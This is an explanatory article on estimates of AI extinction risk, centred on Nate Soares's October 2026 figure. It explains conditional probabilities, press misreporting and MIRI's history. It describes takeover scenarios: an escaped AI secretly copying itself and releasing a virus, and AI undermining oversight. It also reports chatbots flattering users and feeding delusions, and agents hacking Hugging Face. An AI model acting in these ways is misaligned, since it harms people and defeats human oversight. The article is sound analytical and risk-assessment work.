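# Nate Soares's October 2026 estimate of AI extinction risk, compared with other public estimates

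## What an estimate of AI extinction risk says

An estimate of AI extinction risk is a number, usually a percentage, for how likely someone thinks it is that artificial intelligence will cause the death of every human. AI researchers, company heads, forecasters and members of the public have given widely different estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% along with the opinion of Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In October 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, gave a high estimate of "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

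People in the field call such a number a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term dates to at least 2009, when it appeared in a comment on the web forum LessWrong, and it became widely known in 2023. It is handy in conversation, but p(doom) estimates are hard to compare because two people can give the same number and expect quite different futures.

### Degrees of belief

A p(doom) is a degree of belief, a measure of how sure a person is that AI will cause human extinction. Someone who gives 20% is about as confident of that outcome as of drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from a bag of 100 balls in which 20 are red. Anyone can check a meteorologist's 30% forecasts of rain by taking a few hundred days with that forecast and counting how many were wet. Estimates of AI extinction risk can't be checked this way, because such an extinction has never happened and nobody would survive to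 check them if it did. Two careful people can look at the same evidence and hold different degrees of belief without either making an arithmetic mistake.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, suggests making vague predictions testable by tying them to something objective, setting a deadline and waiting, as Harford (2026) describes in *The problem with P(doom)*. Harford points out that waiting is a poor way to test a prediction that everyone will die. But a defined event and a date still let readers compare one person's estimate with another's, even if nobody ever scores either of them.

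People who give these estimates often acknowledge that they are imprecise. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith worked out his estimate in unusual detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), yet found that it still varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. A difference as small as 12% versus 15% therefore means very little, though one as large as 5% versus 50% is worth explaining.

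### The event

A complete estimate has four parts: the event, the period, the conditions it assumes, and whose judgement it is. The event causes the most confusion. In *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, Wright (2026) uses "doom" to mean that AI exterminates all of humankind. Axios notes that other people also count the collapse of civilisation, or humanity's loss of control over society. The meaning of "X-risk", short for existential risk, also varies. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he will use it only for extinction by AI, which is much narrower than its usual sense among philosophers.

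Extinction is the plainest of the terms: the death of every human being. A disaster that kills billions and leaves survivors does not qualify.

Existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also permanent disempowerment and any equally lasting ruin of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves gives examples in which people survive: a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Philosophers group these with extinction because they would destroy a comparable share of the future's potential value.

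Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their future. In the forum post *Taboo P(doom)*, Nathan Barnard imagines two people with the same p(doom). One expects AI to take humans apart for their atoms, and the other expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everybody may live well. Many people would not call the second future doom, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *low p x risk as the bailey for low p doom* argues that a strong form of disempowerment meets the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

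Loss of control, which some writers call an AI takeover, means that AI systems hold decisive power and humans cannot take it back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also counts cases in which regaining control would be possible but extremely costly. It distinguishes active loss of control, where AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would cause humans to lose control even if no AI gained it.

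Existential catastrophe includes both extinction and disempowerment, which are mutually exclusive because disempowered people are still alive. Loss of control can lead to either one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction, since humanity might end up in a dystopia or completely marginalized. Extinction could also happen without loss of control, because people could use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone.

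To be consistent, a person must give an event at least as high a probability as any narrower event it includes. Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so someone who puts extinction at 10% must put existential catastrophe at 10% or more, but someone who puts existential catastrophe at 25% could put extinction anywhere from zero to 25%.

Human extinction may not always be an existential catastrophe. Greaves observes that if other intelligent beings with good lives replaced humanity, the loss of the human species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Carlsmith leaves room for the same doubt by giving only a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He uses "disempowerment" loosely enough to include deaths.

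### The period, the conditions and the judge

Speakers often don't state the period their estimate covers. A commenter on *stop talking about p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls that the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* gave risks up to 2100, whereas most current discussions seem to concern ten years or less. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his end date so that many of his readers, or their children, would live to see whether he was right. If one person extends the period, their estimate can only rise or stay the same. It may barely rise if they expect very capable AI soon and disaster immediately afterwards.

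An unconditional estimate allows for every way events could go, including a treaty that halts AI development or a technical dead end. A conditional estimate assumes that something happens first, though newspapers regularly leave out that condition when they report one. For example, "If someone builds superintelligence, there is a 90% chance that everyone dies" is conditional. A person can believe it and still think extinction is unlikely if they expect that nobody will build superintelligence.

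An estimate may come from one person, a group or a market. A group's estimate is usually reported as the median, or middle answer, which can be 5% even if a sizeable minority answer above 50%. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event occurs, so a price of ten cents suggests a probability near 10%. Prices can't be read this way for extinction, because traders who bet on it could not collect if they were right.

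### Building the number from three factors

Most arguments for a high estimate depend on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, and misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Misalignment already occurs on a small scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the two apart during training. The worry is that a system with a similar fault could be far more capable than the people trying to correct it.

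The chance of extinction within ten years by this route is the product of three chances:

- that someone builds superintelligence early enough in the decade for the rest to follow;
- that humans lose control, if someone does build it in time;
- that everyone dies before the decade is out, if humans do lose control.

If the first probability is 0.7, the second 0.9 and the third 0.85, the result is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.5355, or about 54%. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not anyone's published estimates.

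The "if" in the second and third lines makes those probabilities conditional. The 0.9 is the chance of losing control if superintelligence already exists. The unconditional chance of losing control by this route within the decade is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Multiplying the three unconditional chances, 0.7 × 0.63 × 0.54, would give 24%, because it would triple-count the doubt about whether anyone builds superintelligence in time. Carlsmith likewise makes each premise of his argument conditional on those before it, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates each premise as an unconditional claim, so a premise's probability in one version cannot simply be carried over to the other.

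Now keep the same imaginary person and change the question, one part at a time.

The answer depends partly on the question's condition. If the question is conditional on someone building superintelligence early enough, the first factor, 0.7, drops out and the answer rises to 77%. A weaker condition, such as no government halt, raises it less. If this person's 0.7 includes a 20% chance that governments stop development for the whole decade, then the chance that someone builds superintelligence in time is 0.875 in the remaining 80% of cases, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. The answer assuming no halt is then 67%.

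An estimate for loss of control rather than extinction omits the last factor instead, and comes to 63%. If every permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe, this person's estimate for existential catastrophe by this route is also 63%.

Adjusting for the period is harder because it affects more than one factor. A period of five years instead of ten leaves less time to build superintelligence and less time afterwards for everyone to die. If the first factor falls to 0.3 and the third to 0.6, the estimate is 16%, which is well under half the ten-year figure, so simple division can't convert an estimate from one period to another. Extending the period to 2100 might raise those two factors to 0.95 each, giving 81%. That assumes the middle factor stays at 0.9, which is questionable because researchers will have had decades longer to work on misalignment if superintelligence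 arrives late.

| Question put to the same imaginary person | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction within ten years | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.85 | 54% |
| The same, if someone builds superintelligence early enough | 0.9 × 0.85 | 77% |
| The same, if governments do not halt development | 0.875 × 0.9 × 0.85 | 67% |
| Loss of control within ten years | 0.7 × 0.9 | 63% |
| Extinction within five years | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 16% |
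| Extinction by 2100 | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95 | 81% |

So one person with one set of beliefs can truthfully answer anything from 16% to 81%.

A product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor, so to get above 50% by this route alone, a person must put each of the three factors above 50%. If the three are equal, each must be about 80%. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance gets a total of 12.5%. Moderate disagreements about the steps are therefore enough to produce a wide gap in the total.

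Carlsmith's calculation, a published example of the method, multiplies the probabilities of six steps happening by 2070, each assuming the earlier ones happen. He gave 65% to it becoming feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand the power they could gain, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power. He gave 80% to there being strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to make than unsafe ones that look attractive enough to use. He gave 65% to some of these systems seeking power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage, 40% to this growing into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%, or about 8% if the first step is assumed. By May 2022, his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

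Carlsmith also acknowledged that long chains of steps can bias an estimate downwards. People may set the later factors too low because it is hard to imagine fully that the early steps have come true. They also hesitate to write down a probability near 100%, so each extra step tends to lower the total. Using fewer steps, however, can hide how many separate things must happen. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own six factors, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The product is also a lower bound, because catastrophe might arrive by a path that the steps leave out. The same is true of the three-factor version, which covers only superintelligence that escapes human control. Any chance that people deliberately use AI to kill everyone would add to that total.

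## What Soares said in October 2026 and why

Soares gave his estimate on *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, an Atlantic Re:think podcast that Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, has hosted since 2024. Thompson asked, in Gioino's paraphrase, whether Soares saw a more than 50% chance that humanity would be gone within a decade. Soares replied that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point".

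The interview took place in September or October 2026. Gioino, writing on 27 October, says only that Soares spoke "recently", but Soares talked about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September.

### How to read the answer

The 50% figure came from Thompson. Soares agreed that his own probability was higher but did not say by how much, so his answer is consistent with either 55% or 95%. He also gave no calculation. His phrase "how it looks to me" suggests an overall impression, and Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) describes the figure as his own assessment, not an established scientific forecast.

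The estimate covers the ten years after the interview, until about October 2036. It is slightly less clear what has to happen by then. Thompson asked about humans no longer being around, which is extinction. Soares's reply, "We don't have a decade", could mean that humans will be extinct within ten years, or that humanity's time to save itself will run out within ten years and the deaths will come later. If AI systems took decisive power in 2035 and the last people died in 2038, the statement would be true only on the second reading. The first reading fits better, because Soares was answering a question about survival and told Thompson in the same interview that he was "an AI kills all humans guy".

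It is harder to tell whether the figure allows for governments stopping AI development. Soares said of extinction, "I don't think it's inevitable", and TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we could absolutely still stop this race". Thompson's question set no conditions, so the natural reading is that the estimate is unconditional and counts a halt as one way humanity might survive. On that reading, Soares puts the total chance of survival below 50%, including survival through a treaty, slow technical progress or AI that turns out to be safe.

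Soares may have been describing what he expects if nobody acts, as campaigners sometimes do. If so, his unconditional estimate could be below 50%. For example, if he thought extinction was 60% likely without a halt, and saw a 20% chance of a halt that lasts the whole decade and prevents extinction, the unconditional probability would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%.

But he usually states a condition when he means one, which favours the unconditional reading. A few weeks earlier, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), he wrote that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the "most likely outcome" is that everyone dies. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, he said that building it soon with modern methods would be "a death sentence". The strongest version is in *If Anyone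 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. They write that if any group builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder).

None of these statements answers Thompson's question, because each assumes that someone builds superintelligence.

### How the press reported it

Two headlines presented Soares's estimate as a certainty. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, goes on to say that he is "So Sure We're All Going to Die", but the article puts his estimate at over 50%. Esposito (2026) is titled *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity*, but its own summary also gives the figure as "over 50%". A person who puts extinction at 55% is not sure of it, because they also think humanity has a 45% chance of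 getting through the decade.

The word "sure" had some basis in the interview. Soares compared humanity's position to a game against the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen and said he was sure of the result. He was talking about what happens once people face a superintelligence, but the headline writers applied his confidence to whether AI will cause extinction at all.

Other outlets made his view sound weaker than it is. TechSpot, Tech Times UK and two IBTimes UK articles, *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026) and *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026), used headlines saying that AI "could" wipe out humanity, which even someone who puts the risk at 1% believes. In France, Pujol's *Je n'épargne pas pour ma retraite* (2026) also said that AI could make humanity disappear. Its headline said that Soares no longer believes in the future, which is hard to reconcile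 with his remark that the outcome is not inevitable. Gioino came closest to Soares's view, writing in the opening sentence that AI will "probably" kill everyone.

Nearly all the coverage led with Soares's retirement account and presented the estimate as his reason for not contributing to it, although he stopped contributing about ten years before he gave the estimate.

Wilkins also objects to the estimate itself, arguing that there is no consensus that an AI apocalypse is possible, let alone probable. The lack of consensus is a good reason not to treat Soares's estimate as the finding of a field, but it does not show that the estimate is wrong, which depends on the argument behind it.

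### The argument for extinction

Soares starts from what AI companies are trying to make. He told the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI did not set out to make chatbots, and that most of the leading companies are rushing to create AI that is smarter than humans. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject that Soares co-wrote for MIRI, argues that nothing will hold AI at the human level once it gets there. Its example is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from losing every match against even the weakest professionals to beating the strongest ones every time. Go is a favourable example, because a program can play itself millions of times and always find out who won, while much of what people do gives no such clear score.

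Soares next says that developers grow these systems rather than craft them. Programmers write a training procedure, which uses huge amounts of data and computing power to shape a system until it predicts the data well. They understand the procedure but not the system it produces. When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty line and change it, but an AI model has no such line. Soares told Clearer Thinking that when ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI instructed it to stop and the instruction largely failed. When Elon Musk found his company's chatbot Grok too "woke", retraining led it to call itself "MechaHitler". These cases show that developers' control over their systems was crude in 2025, but not whether it will still be crude when someone builds superintelligence.

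Soares concludes from this that AI systems acquire goals that nobody chose. He relies heavily on a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which kept them healthy as long as such food was scarce. People later invented junk food such as Oreos and Doritos. They also invented birth control, although evolution had "trained" them above all to reproduce. Someone who saw early humans eating well and having children could easily have concluded that they cared about health and reproduction for their own sake. The difference between what evolution selected for and what people wanted became obvious only when technology gave them more options.

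Greenberg objected that companies seem to be getting better at controlling AI, since GPT-5 behaves far better than GPT-3 did. Soares replied that this improvement isn't evidence for either of two theories, because both predict it equally well. One theory is that developers are learning to make AI systems care about the right things. The other is that the systems have strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour during training, as with the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place.

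That reply is sound only if the two theories predict the same thing, and Soares accepts that their predictions differ in unusual situations. He therefore gives most weight to cases such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions. If someone asks a chatbot whether it should tell a person with symptoms of psychosis to get some sleep or that he is the chosen one, it recommends sleep. But chatbots have sometimes encouraged such delusions in real users. Ignorance can't explain this, because the model could give the right answer when asked. By the same reasoning, Soares's theory should lose support if such cases become rarer in situations unlike those in training.

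Greenberg suggested a less alarming explanation, that the chatbot was only seeking the approval its developers had rewarded. Soares agreed that the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The difference matters because developers who rewarded the wrong thing can try to reward something better, but that will not be enough if training tends to leave a system with stray drives whatever they reward. Soares thinks the stray drives are the more pressing problem, and he cites theoretical arguments as well as the comparison with evolution. But evolution is a single case, and he acknowledges that natural selection differs from the process that trains AI.

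The AI's goals do not have to include harming anyone. In Soares's account, a superintelligence that did not care about people would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would "die as a side effect". According to TechSpot, the AI might kill people deliberately because they could switch it off or build a rival, or it might make the planet uninhabitable for them by remaking it to suit its machines. The step from loss of control to extinction requires the AI to care so little about humans that it would not spare them even a small share of the world.

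Soares told Thompson that the real question is how an AI becomes self-sufficient, not how it kills people. Today's systems depend on humans to run power stations and make computer chips, so an AI that killed everyone now would soon stop working. Once AI could run an automated economy, it would no longer have that reason to keep people alive. This framing is useful because people can observe how much of the supply of electricity, chips and machinery still needs human workers, whereas they can only speculate about weapons.

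It also makes the ten-year deadline harder to meet. Somebody has to build superintelligence, and then it has to acquire factories and power plants that run without people, all by 2036. In the book's fictional scenario, an escaped AI secretly runs copies of itself and eventually releases a virus. Gioino reports that Soares thinks a real AI would probably move faster, through an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating pace. But better software alone doesn't build factories or power plants, so much depends on how quickly a very intelligent system could build them or get people to build them for it.

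Soares says he doesn't know how extinction would happen, and he uses the comparison with Carlsen to explain why he thinks he doesn't need to. An amateur playing Carlsen can be confident of losing without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate. An amateur who could predict all of Carlsen's moves would be as good as Carlsen. By this reasoning, it is unreasonable to reject the conclusion just because nobody can describe the exact steps.

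The chess comparison has limits. People know that Carlsen beats amateurs because he has done it many times, but nobody has ever faced a superintelligence. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas humanity would start with all the factories, mines and armies. A strong enough player can win from far behind, but how far depends on the game. Most importantly for Soares's estimate, the comparison applies only once a superintelligence exists, so it isn't evidence about whether companies will build one in the next ten years.

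### What the figure requires

Soares's argument covers only extinction caused by a superintelligence that escapes human control. If that route accounts for his whole figure, he must give each of the three factors a probability above 50%: that superintelligence is built in time, that humans lose control of it, and that everyone dies before the period ends.

His statements about what follows superintelligence suggest that he thinks losing control is very likely. Suppose he puts the chance of that at 95%, and the chance that everyone then dies in time at 95% too. To exceed 50% overall, he needs only about a 55% chance that someone builds superintelligence early enough. If he put that chance at 60%, the other two would have to multiply to more than 83%, or about 91% each. These are minimum values, since his overall estimate may be well above 50%.

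Almost all of his argument concerns the last two probabilities, loss of control and death. The chess comparison and the claims about growing AI systems and stray goals support the first, and the claims about indifference and self-sufficiency support the second. None of them is a reason to expect superintelligence by the early 2030s, and the ten-year figure fails without that expectation, however strong the rest of the case is.

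In 2025, Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. That implies a high probability by 2045, but they gave no number for 2036. Soares had seen another year of progress by the time he spoke to Thompson, which may be why he said "at this point". A month before the podcast interview came out, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary with a review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They listed AI agents that could automate hours-long programming tasks and an Anthropic model with the hacking ability of a nation state. Both are evidence of rapid progress, but they don't establish when superintelligence will arrive.

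### What he wants governments to do

Soares wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI. "The solution is to not build the thing that would kill everybody," he told Thompson. Tech Times UK reports that he would allow narrower uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

Soares thinks countries should treat a rogue superintelligence as at least as serious a danger as nuclear weapons. He considers it the greater danger because a bomb can't escape or make itself more explosive. He pointed to American strikes on Iran's uranium enrichment sites as an example of how a country behaves when it takes a threat seriously. He could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if the people running them were trying to build a superintelligence and had a real chance of succeeding. He was describing how a state might enforce a ban, not calling for attacks on existing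 data centres.

Soares also discussed a treaty to ban the race to superintelligence with the podcast host Jim Rutt. Rutt compared the treaty to a ban on uranium enrichment and tentatively thinks it is a mistake. When Thompson asked what he would do with an unlimited budget, Soares said he would buy the chip supply chain and refuse to sell to AI companies. Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train the largest models, so whoever controlled the supply could stop the training without persuading each company separately.

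His advice to people inside those companies is less firm. Coxon contacted him a day or two before resigning from Anthropic, and Soares suggested he consider organising his co-workers instead of leaving. Coxon resigned anyway and posted on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post brought a wider audience to Soares's warnings, and he told Thompson he was "super glad" Coxon had ignored him. He also took some hope from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because it demonstrated parts of his argument to the public without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm.

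Soares's demands would stand even if the risk were below 50%. In his September essay, he calls "at least a 10% chance" of extinction from a rush to superintelligence a "slightly weaker version" of his own view. Although 10% is far below "most likely", he treats the two as nearly equal reasons for a halt, because he thinks even a 10% chance of killing everyone is far more risk than any company should take.

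## How Soares's and MIRI's earlier views led to the figure

By October 2026 Soares had been warning about AI for twelve years, but he had almost never attached a date to his warnings. He had long been close to certain about what would happen if someone built superintelligence with anything like present methods, while mostly declining to say precisely when someone would build it. A ten-year estimate depends on both views, so explaining his figure requires knowing which of them had changed by the time he spoke to Thompson.

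### MIRI's research and why Soares gave it up

MIRI began with nearly the opposite of its present aim. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided that this assumption was completely wrong. By about 2003 the institute was working on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. From roughly 2006 to 2012 it built communities interested in existential risk and better reasoning, and in 2013 it turned to Agent Foundations, a programme of mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would pursue goals.

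Soares left Google to join MIRI in 2014, and Khan credits him in *Nate Soares* with writing many of MIRI's core technical agendas. He was already pessimistic in October 2014, when the *Financial Times* paraphrased him as giving only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. That implies a 95% chance of failure, but the paraphrase gave no timeframe, and failed safeguards would not necessarily lead to extinction.

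He twice changed his estimate of humanity's chance of success because of his opinion of people rather than any discovery about AI. He raised it to double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him and some important people seemed to grasp the problem well. He lowered it again when the political situation worsened and he concluded that those people understood less than he had thought.

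MIRI moved to more engineering-heavy work in 2017, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. As an example of what went wrong in MIRI's research, he told Clearer Thinking that he and his colleagues had looked for a simple mathematical model of an AI that would let its makers change its goals if they had given it the wrong ones. Every proposed solution had flaws, and he doubted that the real problem would be easier than the simplified one.

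But he stopped mainly because the rest of AI was advancing much faster than alignment research. MIRI's workshops for eminent mathematicians had drawn few of them into the research.

One institute's failure is fairly weak evidence that a problem can't be solved in time. A commenter on MIRI's update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter pointed out that physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory without it.

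### The 2021 review of Carlsmith

Soares gave his most detailed numbers in a review of Carlsmith's report. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, used a three-step version of the argument, which Carlsmith had put at about 5%:

- By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it. Soares gave this 85%.
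- Versions that don't seek power in harmful ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive enough to use. He gave this 95%, assuming the first step.
- The harmful versions, once in use, disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. He gave this 95%, assuming the first two.

The product is 77%. Without the first step it is 90%, his implied estimate if the technology arrives by 2070. Of the 23% chance of avoiding catastrophe, 15 points come from the technology not arriving in time and 8 from things going well once it does. Soares also wrote that most of humanity's chance lay in having more time than he expected. He told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds if AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) came after 2070. So his near-certainty was about AI built soon, by people who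 had not had time to prepare.

Soares thought 77% was a bit low. Catastrophe might come in ways the three steps didn't cover, and he suspected that multiplying steps had biased his answer downward. Carlsmith had also acknowledged this bias, which Soares calls the multi-stage fallacy. As a test, Soares gave quick numbers for Carlsmith's six steps and got 69%, eight points below his three-step answer, although his beliefs had not changed.

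Soares proposed listing what must go right instead. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that handles the problem competently. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival, though these were not Soares's own numbers. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, since a mediocre field could still solve an easy problem. This objection is fair, and it applies in both directions. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps lowers the estimate for whichever outcome requires them all, so the way someone lays out the argument can't settle how likely the catastrophe is.

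The larger disagreement was over how much warning people would get. Carlsmith expected years of work with AI systems capable enough to reveal the real problem. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone brought it under control, the result could be research bans and even threats to bomb computing centres. Soares accepted that such a disaster might change minds, but thought it unlikely to happen, because he expected AI to go too quickly from doing limited damage to being able to kill everyone. He also expected people to waste any warning they did get. He cited Covid as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments would not even ban the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but noted that the public had reacted strongly to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

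On timing, Soares noted that sceptics around 2006 could point to tasks AI couldn't do, such as image recognition and Go, and that AI had since done nearly all of them. The remaining barriers, he said, were "intangibles". He said he would not be shocked to hear that some group was on the brink of AGI, and that the news might come in two years, ten or twenty. But he did predict that truly good computer programming and theorem proving would arrive only "a hair's breadth" before full AGI.

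### Over 90% in 2022

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced that humanity would not solve alignment and should try to die with slightly more dignity. He wrote that doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it from 0% to 0%, though he had once put it nearer 50%. Many readers could not tell how much of this was a joke. A MIRI colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the pessimism was sincere but the 0% was not meant literally. The colleague also denied that everyone at MIRI thought alike. In his survey of researchers about a year earlier, the five MIRI respondents had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

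Yudkowsky then set out his reasons in a long essay, "AGI Ruin". Soares said he mostly agreed with it, and in July he published his own version, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, under his username (So8res, 2022). He put the chance of ruin "in our lifetimes" at over 90%. The estimate covered only misaligned AI, not people misusing AI. He said his unconditional estimate was also above 90%.

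In the post, Soares followed his own advice to Carlsmith. He argued that survival needs many things to go right, including the technical work, the conduct of the teams building AGI and coordination between countries, while ruin needs only some of them to go wrong. He admitted that these are correlated, so one can't simply multiply their probabilities. Several could go right together if humanity handles AI much more competently than he expects, and his estimate of survival can't be lower than the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. Much of the 90% therefore depends on his low opinion of human institutions, for which his main example was again the response to Covid.

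Soares's view may have changed less in a year than the rise from 77% to over 90% suggests, because he had already called the 77% too low, and "our lifetimes" can run past 2070.

### The turn to public warning

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work because, as it explained in its January 2024 strategy update, it thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent extinction. MIRI said in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it had become relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop AI development for a very long time. In May it wrote in its *2024 Communications Strategy* that it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

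MIRI had changed its mind for two reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made them think dangerous AI might need few further inventions. The public and politicians also took the warnings more seriously than MIRI had predicted. When MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone for their p(doom).

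When MIRI turned to campaigning, it described the outlook as "a little less bleak" than a year before. Its staff had lost hope in a technical solution and gained somewhat more in a political one. Not all of them agreed with the change. One, named in the update as Lisa, thought research was still what MIRI could do best and that it should not expect much from regulation within three years.

The update also contains the institute's clearest statement on timing, a poll from autumn 2023 in which most of MIRI's researchers gave their expected date for AGI. The median was nine years away, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one person who answered 52. The poll asked about AGI, not superintelligence or extinction, and MIRI did not publish Soares's own answer.

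### The book and the interviews of 2025

The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional, as the title indicates, and would be just as true or false if nobody built superintelligence until 2060. Critics have sometimes read a deadline into it. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, pairs the book with "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI becomes all-powerful by 2027, and reads both as claims that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That description fits the scenario much better than the book.

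While promoting the book, Soares avoided naming a date. In Bateman and Soares's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), a podcast interview from that September, he said timing was "really hard to call" and compared it to watching the evolution of primates. An observer could have seen some monkeys starting to use tools without knowing when their descendants would build a civilisation. AI may have similar thresholds, and nobody knows where they are. For all anyone knew, he said, it could happen that year or take ten years, but probably not twenty.

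In October 2025, Soares told Clearer Thinking that he could describe scenarios in which less than two years remained and others in which twelve years remained. He called the difference moot because people should start preparing either way. He added that those who said in 2005 that general intelligence was at least 20 years away had been right, and that alignment was still unsolved 20 years later.

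This is a good argument against assuming there is plenty of time, but it doesn't support expecting superintelligence within ten years, because someone who doesn't know where a threshold lies has no more reason to place it in 2030 than in 2045.

Soares gave a higher probability of extinction in 2025 than in October 2026, but this doesn't show that he had become far more optimistic, because the earlier figure had no deadline and assumed that nobody changes course. In August 2025 he told *The Times* of London that the probability was "at least 95%". The Russian news agency TASS reported this as the probability of humanity's demise from AI, without the condition. PanARMENIAN.Net's *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* included the condition that current trends continue, and quoted him comparing humanity's course to driving at a cliff at 100 km/h.

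Yudkowsky's best-known figure is higher still. A *New York Times* reporter wrote in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. But *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, corrects Hinton's statement that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident and calls that an "insane degree of confidence".

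On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares object to single p(doom) figures. They would rather give several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. If listeners mistake the second view for the first, they may stop trying to prevent a disaster that is preventable. Soares's remark in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, a 2025 article in *The Atlantic*, that "We've run out of time" could be misread this way. He meant time to develop adequate technical safeguards, and he still thought governments could stop the race.

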